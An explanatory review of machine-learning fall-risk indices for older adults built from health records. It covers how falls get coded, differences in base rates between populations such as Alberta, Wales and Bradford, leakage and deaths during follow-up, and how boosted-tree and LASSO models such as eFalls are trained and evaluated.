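# Machine-learning fall-risk indices built from administrative health records: calibration, fairness and clinical use

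## What a fall-risk index is and why health systems want one

A fall-risk index uses a person's existing health records to estimate their chance of a recorded fall within a set period, usually the next twelve months. A statistical or machine-learning method fits a formula to the histories of past patients. The formula then calculates each person's probability from what their records hold on a given day, such as age, diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier hospital stays. *Predicting falls-related admissions in older adults in Alberta, Canada* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for that province, and *Development and external validation of the eFalls tool* (Archer, Relton and colleagues, 2024) describes eFalls, a model built from Welsh records. Both predict falls that lead to emergency or hospital care, though eFalls also counts fractures.

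*World guidelines for falls prevention and management for older adults* (Montero-Odasso, van der Velde and colleagues, 2022) defines a fall as any event in which a person unintentionally ends up on the ground or another lower level. In the United States, more than 14 million people aged 65 and older, or one in four, report a fall each year, according to *Older Adult Falls Data* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). About 37% of those who fall report an injury that needed medical treatment or restricted their usual activities for at least a day. The age-adjusted death rate from falls rose by 21% between 2018 and 2024, from 64.7 to 78.4 per 100,000 older people. The National Safety Council's *Older Adult Falls* reports 43,020 deaths in 2024 and more than 3.85 million emergency department visits in 2023, and the CDC counts about a million hospital stays a year.

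England had around 210,000 emergency admissions for falls among people over 65 in 2022/23, and about 70% of those patients were 80 or older. These figures come from *New guideline will help cut falls and related hospital admissions*, the announcement of a 2025 guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England. The same announcement puts the yearly cost of fragility fractures, most often the result of a fall, at £4.4 billion for the UK, including £1.1 billion for social care. Between 18% and 33% of people who break a hip die within a year. The English trend is flatter than the American one: the admission rate for falls rose slightly in 2023/24 but stayed below its 2010/11 level, according to the government's *Public Health Outcomes Framework* (2025). Across high-income countries, Montero-Odasso and colleagues estimate that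 falls account for roughly 1% of all health spending.

Health services can offer several kinds of help to people at risk of falling. Exercise programmes train strength and balance. In a medication review, a clinician looks for drugs that make falls more likely, such as sedatives, tranquillisers and antidepressants, and adjusts them where possible. An occupational therapist or another trained worker can visit the home to look for uneven floors and poor lighting, and may recommend grab rails. The most thorough option is a multifactorial assessment, which NICE calls a "comprehensive falls assessment". Clinicians examine the person, check gait and balance, ask about dizziness, and draw up a plan for each risk factor they find.

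All of this takes staff time, especially the multifactorial assessment, so a service has to choose whom to see. NICE recommends the comprehensive assessment for people who have fallen in the past year and also meet another criterion, such as frailty, an injury from the fall, a loss of consciousness, or a second fall. Someone who has never fallen does not qualify under that rule, even if they are very likely to fall.

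### Finding the people at risk

The simplest way to find people at risk is to ask them whether they have fallen. According to the CDC, one fall doubles the chance of another, and *Development and validation of an algorithm to assess risk of first-time falling*, a study of home-care clients, reports a threefold increase. But fewer than half of older Americans who fall tell their doctor, so Montero-Odasso and colleagues want clinicians to ask older people about falls at every visit, whatever its purpose. Even if everyone answered accurately, a history of falling could not identify people who are about to fall for the first time. Archer and colleagues reasonably call this approach "largely reactive", since a person may already have broken a hip by the time they qualify for help.

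Clinicians can also test gait and balance directly. In the Timed Up and Go test, for example, someone times how long a person takes to stand up from a chair, walk three metres, turn, walk back and sit down. These tests measure something close to the cause of many falls, and they work for people who have not fallen yet. However, they require the person to be present, a member of staff and a few minutes of clinic time, which Archer and colleagues describe as a barrier in busy practices. They also do not predict falls especially well on their own. *A systematic review of fall prediction models for community-dwelling older adults* (Dormosh, van de Loo and colleagues, 2024) describes the predictive performance of both Timed Up and Go and the Berg Balance Scale, a longer set of balance tasks, as low.

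Some health systems pursue fall-risk scores computed from records, although NICE advises against prediction tools, because the scores can cover every older person in the system without anyone attending a clinic or filling in a form. The system can run the calculation overnight and repeat it the next month. The records also include people who rarely join research studies, such as the very old and those with dementia. The formula can give a high risk to a person with no recorded fall, based on age, illnesses and medicines, so prevention could start before the first fall. Coverage depends on the model's design, though. The Alberta model applies only to people with at least one earlier hospital admission, so a healthy 80-year-old who has never been an inpatient gets no score.

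The records lack much of what a physiotherapist would want to know. Dormosh and colleagues compared models from routine records with models from research studies and found that routine data contain almost no measures of gait, balance or physical ability. The records also omit hazards at home, such as loose rugs and steep stairs. Many falls are missing too, because someone who gets up unhurt usually has no reason to call a doctor. The share of people with a fall ranged from 1.6% to 13.1% in the studies that used routine records, and from 5.4% to 60.4% in the research studies, where investigators had generally asked participants about their falls.

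An item in a fall-risk index can predict falls without causing them. A prescription may raise a person's predicted risk because the drug causes dizziness, or because the people who take it tend to be frail, and the formula works equally well in either case. A high score is therefore a reason to assess someone, but a poor guide to what the assessment will find or which treatment will help.

### Two kinds of record, and a different kind of score

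The sources that researchers often group as "routinely collected data" include two kinds of record that differ in ways that affect an index. Administrative health data are the records a health system makes to run and pay for care: hospital discharge abstracts, emergency visits, physicians' claims and dispensed prescriptions. They follow a person from one provider to another, and in a system with a single public payer they cover nearly everybody. However, they contain little clinical detail. A physician's claim, for example, records a visit and a diagnosis code but not how the patient walked.

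An electronic health record (EHR) is the clinical record that a practice or hospital keeps for its own use. It can hold body mass index, smoking, symptoms and test results, so a model built from EHR data can in principle use more information, but in practice many of these fields are empty. The Welsh general-practice records used for eFalls had no body mass index for 35% of people and no entry on alcohol for 97%. Archer and colleagues assumed that people did not have a diagnosis or prescription if it was missing from their record. This assumption is hard to avoid with such records, but it will sometimes be wrong.

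The Alberta model uses only administrative data. eFalls takes its predictors from general-practice EHRs and its outcome from linked emergency and hospital records. A provincial health authority that has claims and discharge abstracts but no access to family doctors' records therefore could not compute eFalls in its current form.

Both indices differ from the scores that nurses use on hospital wards. On the Morse Fall Scale, the best known ward score, a nurse gives an inpatient points for factors such as a previous fall, a walking aid, an intravenous line or a weak gait, and the total guides precautions during that stay. A population index estimates risk over the coming year for people who mostly live at home, and it requires no examination. *Risk prediction models for falls in hospitalized older patients* (2025) describes the accuracy of ward scores as often lacking. Because the two kinds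 of tool differ in these ways, evidence about one does not apply to the other.

The research literature sometimes blurs the distinction between predicting falls in hospital and predicting falls outside it. *A scoping review of machine learning models to predict risk of falls* (Capodici, Fanconi and colleagues, 2025) sorted 19 studies into 12 of people outside hospital and seven of inpatients. It placed the Alberta model among the inpatient studies, probably because the model requires an earlier admission. But the model predicts an emergency visit or admission over the following year, not a fall on the ward.

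### Order, probability and cut-off

Three terms appear in every evaluation of these indices, and a hypothetical example can explain them. Suppose a health authority calculates the index for 1,000 residents over 65 and lists them from highest to lowest predicted risk. Suppose also that 50 of them will need hospital care for a fall in the coming year, a base rate of 5%.

Discrimination is how consistently the index ranks the 50 people who will fall above the 950 who will not. The usual measure is the c-statistic, also called the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who will fall has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who will not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

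Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the rate at which people actually fall. If 100 people have a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 of them should fall. If only five do, the model has overestimated their risk by a factor of two.

A risk threshold is the predicted risk above which the authority offers a service, such as a falls assessment. It might invite 120 of the 1,000 people with a threshold of 10%, and perhaps 30 with a threshold of 20%.

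Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration. If every predicted risk on the same list were doubled, the order of the names and the c-statistic would not change, but a person whose predicted risk was 6% would now be at 12%. An authority that invites the top 100 names would still invite the same people and would not notice the error. If it instead invited everyone above 10%, it would now include that person and others like them, and could fill its clinics with people at fairly low risk.

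*Improved accuracy and efficiency of primary care fall risk screening* (Song, Latham and colleagues, 2024) compared screening questions with machine-learning models in a US health system of 16 institutions. The study measured how well answers to three questions from a common screening questionnaire predicted a later fall injury, then trained models on the EHRs to predict the same thing. The questions reached an AUC (c-statistic) of at most 0.59, not far above guessing, and the best model reached 0.76. Questions about past falls and unsteadiness might do better at predicting all falls, including those that cause no injury.

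### The field as it stood in 2021

By the start of this decade, researchers had built many fall models but had externally validated few of them, meaning tested them on people other than those they were built on. The standard account is *Predicting falls in community-dwelling older adults*, a 2021 systematic review by Gade, Jørgensen and colleagues. It covered 30 studies, chosen from 11,789 publications, with 86,369 participants in total. The studies reported 72 models, of which 69 were new and only three were external validations.

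The studies reported no measure of discrimination for 32 of the 72 models. Among the rest, the AUC ranged from 0.49, no better than chance, to 0.87. The three validated models had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.69. The studies reported calibration for only seven models, and researchers checked six of those only on the people whose data they had used to build the model, where a good fit is almost automatic. The seventh, which was checked on new people, overestimated risk for those at high risk and underestimated it for those at low risk.

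Gade and colleagues rated every model at high risk of bias because of flaws in the studies that could make the reported performance misleading. In 13 of the 30 studies, researchers dropped participants with missing data. About a third of the studies did not define a fall. Only four had participants record falls daily and report them monthly, as specialists recommend, and many excluded people with disabilities or poor mobility, who are most likely to fall. The reviewers concluded that they could not recommend any of the models for clinical practice.

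That verdict is out of date, because the literature search ended in January 2020. It was also never quite the relevant one for indices built on health records. Gade and colleagues left out retrospective studies, in which the data exist before the research begins, and models that predict only injurious falls. Those two rules exclude most of what a health system would compute from its own files.

Dormosh and colleagues later filled that gap with a search up to January 2023, which found seven models built from routine records and 23 from research studies. The record-based studies were far larger, with a median of 90,441 people compared with 1,365, but the AUCs were similar, at 0.71 to 0.81 for the record-based models and 0.65 to 0.88 for the others. Researchers had reported calibration for four of the seven record-based models and externally validated one. All seven were again rated at high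 risk of bias, but this rating is less informative than it seems because PROBAST, the standard checklist, assigns it by default to data not collected for research. The reviewers still declined to recommend any of the models before more external validation and studies of their effect on care.

Models that use more elaborate algorithms are still rarely tested outside the data used to build them. In *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models for Predicting Future Falls*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 studies up to February 2026 and found that only one model had been externally validated and that calibration was still seldom reported. eFalls, which appeared after Dormosh and colleagues had closed their search, is an exception on both counts. Archer and colleagues tested it on 81,685 people in and around Bradford, in the north of England, and reported its calibration there, including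 where it was poor.

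## How a fall gets into the records, and which falls do not

Developers use recorded falls both to train a fall-risk index and to test it, so someone whose fall never reached the database counts as a person who did not fall. The index therefore predicts only falls that led to a certain kind of care and were then recorded and coded. How many falls go unrecorded varies a great deal from place to place.

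### From the kitchen floor to a database

If an 82-year-old woman slips in her kitchen, gets up with a bruise and tells nobody, no record of the fall exists. If she mentions it to her family doctor, the practice may note it, but an index that counts only emergency and hospital care will miss it unless she also goes to hospital. For many people, a hospital visit is the only chance to record the fall, because the emergency department is often their only healthcare contact afterwards, according to *Association between polypharmacy, fall-risk increasing drugs, and fall characteristics in older adults*.

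Parachute (2022), an injury-prevention charity, reports that 5.8% of Canadians aged 65 and over (58 per 1,000) described a fall injury in the past 12 months in a 2017–2018 survey. Hospitals counted about 64 emergency visits and 15 hospitalisations for falls per 1,000 older people. The visit rate can exceed the survey rate because the survey counts each person once, while some people visit hospital more than once. An index that counted only hospitalisations would have roughly a quarter as many events as one that counted emergency visits.

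At the hospital, a doctor examines the woman's wrist and writes a note. If the doctor mentions that she slipped, the fall is at least in the text. If the doctor describes only a painful, swollen wrist, nobody working from the records later can tell that she fell.

A coder then translates the note into codes from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The broken wrist gets an injury code, and a separate "external cause" code can record how the injury happened. Codes W00 to W19 cover unintentional falls, such as tripping on level ground or falling down stairs. A search for falls will find the woman's visit only if the coder adds one of these codes. Taseh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performance of Natural Language Processing versus International Classification of Diseases Codes* that external-cause codes are usually recommended but not mandatory everywhere,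 and that many providers code only the result of the fall, such as a hip fracture.

Fracture codes can recover some of these cases. *The associations of multimorbidity with fall- and fracture-related hospitalisations* reports that at least 90% of hip and forearm fractures result from a fall to the ground. A broken wrist in an 82-year-old is therefore good evidence of a fall, even without a W code. But only about 5% of falls cause a fracture. If the woman had hit her head or lain on the floor for hours without breaking a bone, a search for fractures would miss her fall.

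### How many falls the codes miss

Researchers can measure the loss by comparing the notes with the codes. *Comparing Strategies for Identifying Falls in Older Adult Emergency Department Visits* (Patterson, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2020) did this for 494 visits by people aged 65 and over to one American academic hospital. Two trained reviewers read the doctors' notes and found that a fall contributed to 119 of the visits. The team then tried several automatic ways of finding those 119. The counts below follow from the percentages the paper reports.

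| Method | Falls found, of 119 | Sensitivity | Other visits wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main complaint on arrival | 71 | 59.7% | 1 |
| Fall codes only | 84 | 70.6% | 1 |
| Fall codes or injury codes | 94 | 79.0% | 14 |
| Fall codes or main complaint | 98 | 82.4% | 2 |
| Rule-based search of the notes | 114 | 95.8% | 10 |

Fall codes were almost always right, but 35 of the 119 falls had none. Adding injury codes recovered 10 of these falls but also brought in 13 more visits unrelated to a fall. Adding the main complaint, which triage staff record on arrival, recovered more falls and brought in fewer unrelated visits. All the sensitivities are probably somewhat too high, as Patterson and colleagues acknowledge, because the reviewers could not find a fall that the doctor had left out of the note.

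Codes can do much worse than this. Taseh and colleagues found that even among patients whose falls had caused hip fractures, ICD codes identified only 26% of the falls, while an algorithm that searched the clinical notes identified up to 98%. The coders had presumably recorded the fracture but not the fall.

Falls on hospital wards are a separate problem. Cheligeer, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *BERT-Based Neural Network for Inpatient Fall Detection From Electronic Medical Records*, had nurses review the charts of 4,323 adults admitted to three hospitals in Calgary, Alberta, of whom 142 had fallen during their stay. In the test data, ICD-10 fall codes identified 27.9% of the falls (confidence interval 15.3% to 43.7%), and only 11.1% of the patients with such a code had fallen on the ward. Many of the rest had probably been admitted because of a fall at home, since the codes do not separate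 the two well. The 27.9% therefore does not apply to the emergency visits and admissions that the Alberta index predicts.

Cheligeer and colleagues also trained a small language model on the progress notes that ward staff write. When they set it to miss as few falls as possible, it caught 97.7% of them, but only 15.6% of its alarms were correct. When they set it to avoid false alarms, 85.7% of its alarms were correct, but it caught 27.9% of the falls, the same share as the codes did. An intermediate setting caught about two-thirds of the falls, with about 60% of alarms correct.

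Newer language models can read notes without special training, but the results still depend on where the notes come from. *Improving postsurgical fall detection for older Americans using LLM-driven analysis* tested three open models on falls after surgery. The best of them, Mixtral-8×7B, found 67% of the falls at Stanford Health Care and 94% at the Veterans Health Administration. Mixtral-8×7B is now several generations old, and current models might well close that gap. But they would not help an index built from claims or discharge abstracts, because those files contain no notes.

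Whose falls the codes miss matters more for a fall-risk index than how many they miss. If the codes missed 30% of falls at random, every predicted risk would be too low by about the same factor, and the ranking of patients would barely change. But the omissions are unlikely to be random. A coder may well record the fall of someone with a cut head but leave out the fall of a patient who came in with pneumonia and also fell. A model trained on such data would rank people partly by how likely a coder is to record their falls, and the same would happen if hospitals recorded falls less fully in some social groups. *Evaluation of falls detected by natural language processing algorithm* (Hekman, Maru and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that code-based definitions undercount falls, and compares the characteristics of emergency patients whose falls appear only in the notes with those of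 patients whose falls have a code.

### What each index counts as a fall

The Alberta study has "falls-related admissions" in its title but also counts emergency visits, so it includes a person who spends three hours in the emergency department and goes home. This is a sensible outcome for a prevention service, but readers who take "admission" in its ordinary sense will think the predicted events are more serious than they are.

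A broken hip is often coded without the fall that caused it. eFalls avoids this problem by counting fractures as well as falls, which could make a large difference given Taseh's 26%. However, some fractures have another cause, such as a car accident.

Heo, Seok and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of a machine learning-based fall-related injury risk prediction model*, had no fall codes because the external-cause codes in their national sample of Korean insurance claims were masked for privacy. They instead counted emergency visits and admissions in which one of the first two diagnoses was an injury that often follows a fall, such as a fracture of the hip or forearm, a dislocated shoulder or a brain injury. Their model therefore predicts certain kinds of serious injury. Most of these injuries in older people probably come from falls, but the data cannot confirm this for any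 one patient.

Two further British models have outcomes at opposite ends of the range. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (Yan, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) used records from Lothian, the region around Edinburgh, and counted a fall or a low-energy fracture of the hip, wrist or upper arm wherever it was recorded, including in general practice, so the woman who told only her family doctor could count. *Development and external validation of a risk prediction model for falls* defines the outcome of STRATIFY-Falls, a model for people who might need blood-pressure treatment, as a hospital admission or death with a fall as the primary diagnosis. STRATIFY-Falls therefore does not count a fall if the hospital lists the hip fracture first and the fall second.

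### Why the recorded rates differ so much

The base rate (the share of people with the outcome) differs more than fivefold between these populations. The table also includes a group from *The risk of fall-related hospitalisations at entry into permanent residential aged care*, an Australian study of people moving into care homes.

| Population | Who is included | Outcome | Follow-up | Share with outcome |
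|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta, 2019 | Aged 65+, with an earlier hospital admission | Emergency visit or hospitalisation for a fall | 1 year | 9.5% |
| Wales, 2018–19 | Aged 65+, registered with a general practice | Emergency visit or admission with a fall or fracture | 1 year | 4.9% |
| Bradford, 2019 | As in Wales | As in Wales | 1 year | 2.9% |
| Korea, 2019 | Older outpatients with a prescription for more than 30 days | Emergency visit or admission with a fall-type injury | 3 to 6 months | 1.7% |
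| Australia, 2009–2016 | Aged 65+, entering a care home | Hospitalisation for a fall | 1 year | 9.8% |

The table omits Lothian because the study there has no fixed one-year outcome. Yan and colleagues followed people over 50 from as early as January 2015 until February 2020 and modelled the time to the first fall or fracture. The share who had one during the study depends on how long each person was followed, so comparing it with a one-year rate would be misleading. Including people in their fifties, who fall less often than people over 65, also lowers the figure.

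The Korean rate is low largely because the follow-up is short. People entered the study between July and September and left it at the end of December. About 1.0% had an injury within the first three months. Heo and colleagues also excluded anyone with a fall-related injury in the three months before entry, so that a follow-up appointment for an old fracture would not count as a new fall. This is reasonable, but it removes people known to be at high risk because of a recent fall.

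Eligibility explains much of Alberta's high rate. The national figure of 64 emergency visits per 1,000 older Canadians means that at most 6.4% of them made such a visit in a year. Alberta's 9.5% is well above that, and the obvious reason is that everyone in the study had already been in hospital at least once. The Australian group has a similar rate for a narrower outcome, hospitalisation alone, but its median age is 85 and its members had just become unable to live at home.

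The gap between Wales and Bradford is harder to explain, because Archer and colleagues used the same age limit, outcome and follow-up in both. In Bradford, 12.0% of older people were recorded as severely frail, compared with 3.4% in Wales, and the median age was a year higher. Yet within every frailty category, a smaller share of people in Bradford had a recorded fall or fracture. The figure was 10.5% of the severely frail, compared with 15.6% in Wales, and 0.6% of the fit, compared with 2.5%. If each frailty category in Bradford had matched the Welsh rate, about 6.5% of its older people would have had a recorded fall or fracture, more than double the actual 2.9%.

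Differences in recording seem more likely than a real difference in falls to explain why frail people in Bradford appear to fall half as often as those in Wales. Bradford's hospital data may capture fewer falls, or its general practices may record more of the illnesses and problems that make up the frailty score, so that a "severely frail" person there is less frail than one in Wales. The two databases use different coding systems in general practice, and their smoking records show how poorly the data can match. In Wales, 41% of people are recorded as former smokers, but in Bradford only 16 people out of 81,685 are, which cannot be true.

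Falls can also go missing when databases are linked. In the Welsh data, 129,745 people had no deprivation score, which researchers normally assign from a home address. Only 1.5% of them had a recorded fall or fracture, compared with 5.7% of everyone else. Some may have moved away while still on a practice's list, or the system may have failed to match their records, in which case their hospital visits would be missing too. Archer and colleagues found that the model performed notably poorly in this group. The difference was much smaller in the Bradford data, at 2.4% compared with 3.1%.

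STRATIFY-Falls applied one outcome definition to two databases of British general-practice records. During up to ten years of follow-up, about 3.5% of people in the first database and 5.4% in the second had a serious fall. Some of that gap may reflect differences in how long people stayed in each database. Either way, a health authority that adopts an index from elsewhere should expect its own base rate to differ from the developers', which affects the accuracy of every predicted risk.

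### Predictors and the index date

Developers choose an index date, the day on which the model makes its prediction. They build predictors from the medical history in a look-back window before that date and count falls in a follow-up window after it. *Development and Internal Validation of a Risk Prediction Model for Falls* describes a simple example, a Dutch general-practice model with an index date of 31 December 2018. The researchers took predictors from the 12 months of records before that date and counted falls in the 12 months after it, also searching the doctors' free text for falls.

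The length of the look-back period is a compromise. Heo and colleagues, working in Korea, used six months for diagnoses and earlier injuries, so a person who broke a hip eight months before the index date would appear to have no such history unless a later claim mentioned it. A longer period would catch the fracture, but it works only for people whose records go back that far, and someone who has just moved to the area will look healthier than they are. Medicines need a different rule, because a prescription from five months ago may have run out. Heo and colleagues worked out what each person was taking on the index date from when each prescription was filled and how many days it covered.

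Like the eFalls team, most developers assume that a patient with no code for a condition within the window does not have it. The Lothian data show that this can be far from true. Yan and colleagues report that 27.1% of their cohort had received ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood-pressure drug, but only 21.3% had a record of high blood pressure. Doctors also prescribe these drugs for heart failure and kidney disease, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, especially as many people with high blood pressure take other drugs instead. A model can partly make up for missing diagnoses by using prescriptions.

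A blank cannot sensibly mean "none" for measurements such as body mass index, so eFalls treats "missing" as a category of its own. In Wales, 2.6% of people with no recorded body mass index had a fall or fracture, compared with 6.0% of those with one, probably because practices weigh the patients who come in often, and those patients tend to be ill. The category is also unreliable because it depends on local recording habits. Body mass index was missing for only 5% of people in Bradford, a far smaller share than in Wales.

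A more serious error is leakage, in which information from after the index date gets into the model or into the choice of people to study. For example, a predictor might include an X-ray ordered because of the fall itself. Leakage through eligibility rules is easier to overlook. *Predicting Falls and When to Intervene in Older People* (Smith, de Lusignan and colleagues, 2016) describes a model built from general-practice and hospital records for 74,751 people in North West London. The study included only people who were registered with their practice for a year before the index date and a year after it. This rule excluded anyone who died or moved during the follow-up year, including people who died of a fall. A service using the model cannot apply the same rule, because it cannot know who will die or move in the coming year.

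Heo and colleagues excluded people who died within three months without a fall injury, but kept those who had one. This raises the apparent risk among people near death. Suppose 1,000 very frail people enter such a study, 100 fall and another 150 die without falling. Removing the 150 deaths raises the share who fall from 10% to 11.8% (100 of 850). The Alberta study excluded people who left the province, which creates a similar problem if they left after the index date.

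Timing can cause leakage even when every date is correct. Hospitals usually finish coding a stay after the patient has gone home, so a discharge from late December may not reach the database until weeks later. A researcher working with old data has the complete record and may use it as a predictor for an index date of 31 December, when a live system would not yet have had it. Developers can avoid this by limiting predictors to records that had reached the database by the index date.

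### Deaths during follow-up

A person who dies in March cannot have a fall in June. Archer and colleagues kept people who died in the data for the full 12 months and counted them as not having fallen unless they fell before dying. eFalls therefore estimates the chance that someone will have a recorded fall or fracture before they die or the year ends. This is the right quantity for planning a service, but low scores are ambiguous because, as the developers acknowledge, a person may have a low predicted risk of falling because they are likely to die.

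The usual alternative is a survival model, which follows each person until they fall, die or leave the study. The simplest kind treats a death like a move to another region. It stops following the person at that point and assumes that they would have gone on to fall at the same rate as similar people who remained. Suppose that 1,000 care-home residents are followed for a year. In the first six months 100 fall, and at the end of those six months 300 others die without having fallen. Of the 600 who remain, 60 fall in the second six months, so 160 people, or 16%, fall during the year. The simple method combines the 10% risk in each half-year as 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) and gives 19%, which would be the risk if nobody died.

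Yan and colleagues fitted their Lothian model in this way, with follow-up of up to five years, so its predicted risks for the oldest patients probably exceed the share who will fall before they die. A Fine–Gray model avoids this problem by estimating the chance of a fall given that some people die first, which would be 16% in the example. STRATIFY-Falls used a Fine–Gray model because it predicted falls over ten years, and the Australian care-home study used one because its residents were so old.

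Archer and colleagues expect deaths to have little effect on eFalls because the follow-up is short and only 3.8% of people in Wales and 4.3% in Bradford died during it. This is surely right for the average 70-year-old. But in Bradford more people died than had a recorded fall or fracture, and the deaths must have been concentrated among the very old and frail, the people a falls service would most want to find.

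## How the models are trained and how well they rank people

Once developers have chosen the outcome and the index date, they arrange the records in a table with one row per person. Each row holds the person's predictors and a 1 or a 0 for whether they had a recorded fall during follow-up. To train the model, developers search for a formula that turns the predictors into a probability and fits the known outcomes, but not so closely that it predicts poorly for new people. The Alberta team used boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method, while the eFalls team used a form of regression, the standard method in medical statistics.

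### Boosted trees and the Alberta model

A decision tree divides people with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 80 and whether they visited an emergency department in the past six months. Everyone who reaches the same end point, or leaf, gets the same prediction. A single small tree gives only rough predictions. Gradient boosting adds up the predictions of hundreds of small trees, fitting each new tree to the error left by the earlier ones.

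In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 95 fell, the same rate as in Alberta. The procedure begins by giving everyone a prediction of 9.5%. Each person's error is their outcome minus their prediction, which is 0.905 for someone who fell and −0.095 for someone who did not. The first tree uses whichever question best separates the positive errors from the negative ones. In this example, the question is whether the person had an emergency visit for a fall in the previous year. Of the 200 people who had one, 40 fell again (20%), compared with 55 of the other 800 (6.9%).

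The procedure raises the prediction for the first group and lowers it for the second, but only by a fraction of the full correction, often a tenth or less. With a tenth, the two predictions become about 10.6% and 9.2%. The procedure corrects the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of falling divided by the chance of not falling, so every prediction stays between 0% and 100%. It then recalculates everyone's error and fits a second tree to the new errors. This tree may use the same question again, or it may use the number of medicines if that now separates the errors better.

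Small steps make the final formula depend less on any single tree. A tree with several questions in a row can pick up combinations of predictors. If sedatives raise the risk of falling much more in people with Parkinson's disease, a boosted model can find this without anyone specifying the combination in advance.

This flexibility is also a drawback, because a long enough series of trees will start to fit chance patterns in the training data. In 2020, Ye, Li and colleagues built a boosted model from the records of 265,225 older people in Maine (*Identification of elders at higher risk for fall*). Its c-statistic was 0.862 for the people whose records were used to train it and 0.807 for the rest. Developers usually hold back part of the training data and stop adding trees when predictions for that part no longer improve.

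CatBoost, XGBoost (which Ye and colleagues used) and LightGBM are widely used boosting programs. The Russian technology company Yandex developed CatBoost, whose name is short for "categorical boosting". Health records contain many categories, such as diagnosis codes and hospitals, that have no natural order. A tree can only split on ordered values, so the program has to convert each category into a number.

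The obvious conversion is to replace a category with the share of its members who fell. But if only one person in the data has a certain diagnosis, that share is 0% or 100%, which is simply that person's own outcome. The trees would come to rely on a number that looks perfect in training and is useless for new patients. This is a form of leakage. CatBoost avoids it by putting the training rows in random order and using only the people who come earlier in that order:

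value = (earlier people in the category who fell + a × overall rate) ÷ (earlier people in the category + a)

The constant a sets how strongly the formula pulls small categories towards the average. If a is 1, the overall rate is 9.5% and three of nine earlier people with the diagnosis fell, the value is (3 + 0.095) ÷ 10, or about 0.31. The first person with the diagnosis gets the overall rate, 0.095. The formula never uses a person's outcome to calculate that person's value. The program repeats the calculation with several random orders, because values near the start of any one order are based on very few people. For a new patient, it calculates the value from everyone in the training data.

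*Predicting falls-related admissions in older adults in Alberta, Canada* included 224,445 participants. The team trained a CatBoost model on data from 2018 and tested it on data from 2019, which covered 203,584 people and 19,389 fall-related events. The c-statistic was 0.70.

The model did better at the very top of the list, where 40% to 50% of people had a recorded fall, four to five times the average. A falls service would want to see these people, but such a small group can contain only a small share of all falls. The top 1% of the test population would be about 2,000 people, and if 45% of them fell, they would account for fewer than 5% of the 19,389 events.

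Testing the model on 2019 records will show whether it has only fitted chance patterns in the 2018 data. But the 2019 records came from the same hospitals and coders, and most of the people in them were presumably in the 2018 data too, so the result is weak evidence about how the model would perform in another province.

### The penalised regression behind eFalls

Logistic regression gives each predictor a coefficient, multiplies it by the person's value for that predictor, and adds up the results. The total is the linear predictor:

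LP = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

For a diagnosis, x is 1 if the person has it and 0 if not. The logistic formula then turns the total into a probability:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−LP))

A person with a linear predictor of −3 has a risk of 4.7%. If they also had a diagnosis with a coefficient of 0.7, their linear predictor would be −2.3 and their risk 9.1%. A coefficient of 0.7 doubles the odds of a fall. The method's main restriction is that this effect is the same for everyone, whatever else is in their record. A regression can give a sedative more weight in someone with Parkinson's disease only if the developers add a term for that combination.

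Ordinary logistic regression chooses the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable, as measured by the log-likelihood. With dozens of predictors, some will get a sizeable coefficient by chance. The LASSO (Least Absolute Shrinkage and Selection Operator) discourages this by subtracting a penalty, so that the fitting procedure looks for the coefficients with the highest value of:

log-likelihood − λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|)

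The LASSO penalises each coefficient in proportion to its size. The penalty per unit is the same for small and large coefficients, so a predictor that improves the fit by less than the penalty gets a coefficient of exactly zero and drops out of the model. The remaining coefficients shrink towards zero. When two predictors carry almost the same information, the LASSO may keep only one, so a predictor missing from the final model may still be related to falls.

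Archer and colleagues used the Welsh records to choose the penalty's strength, λ. They divided the records into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and measured its error on the tenth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. They did this for a range of λ values and kept the one with the lowest error.

The model's developers began with 80 candidate variables. Thirty-six came from the electronic frailty index, which counts illnesses and problems in general-practice records, and the other 44 came mainly from reviews of earlier research. Risk may not rise in a straight line with age or the number of medicines, so they fitted curves for both before applying the LASSO. The final model has 75 predictors.

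The penalty removed few predictors because the Welsh dataset is so large. The team calculated that the model needed at least 2,445 people with a fall or fracture, and the data contained 32,097. With that many, even a weak predictor can improve the fit enough to stay in the model.

Archer and colleagues included the number of medicines a person takes, but not the individual drugs. They explain that separate drugs would have made the model much more complex and required a larger sample. The need for a larger sample is not very convincing, because they had 13 times the number of events they needed. Complexity is a better reason, since a shorter formula is easier to install in the software that practices use. They also published the equation, so researchers elsewhere can test exactly the same model. A model made of several hundred trees is too long to print on a page, but a team can share it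 as a file.

eFalls had a c-statistic of 0.72 among 660,417 people in Wales. The team also grouped the Welsh population by the deprivation of the area where people lived, then repeatedly built the model without one group and tested it on that group. The average c-statistic was again 0.72, but the value for a new group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85. A separate team in Leeds applied the finished equation to the Bradford data. There, the c-statistic was 0.82 overall and above 0.6 in every practice, but only 0.64 among people with severe frailty.

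### Why the c-statistic changes when the model does not

A model usually ranks people less well in a new place than in the data used to build it. eFalls ranked people better in a new place, but the same formula, applied to different people, ranked them much less well in one part of the Bradford population.

The c-statistic compares pairs of people, so it depends on how much the risks within each pair differ. If a model gives everyone a risk of either 2% or 20%, and both figures are exactly right, its c-statistic is 0.73 in a population split evenly between the two groups. In a clinic where nine out of ten patients belong to the high-risk group, it is 0.55, even though every predicted risk is still correct. Most pairs in the clinic have the same predicted risk, and each tie counts as half.

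Archer and colleagues explain the result among the severely frail in much the same way. Almost all of these people are old, ill and on many medicines, so their records contain less to tell them apart. This is not a fault in the formula, but it matters for a falls service because the severely frail made up 12% of older people in Bradford and had 43% of the recorded falls and fractures. If a service already knows who is severely frail but can see only some of them, eFalls would give it limited help in choosing which of them to see.

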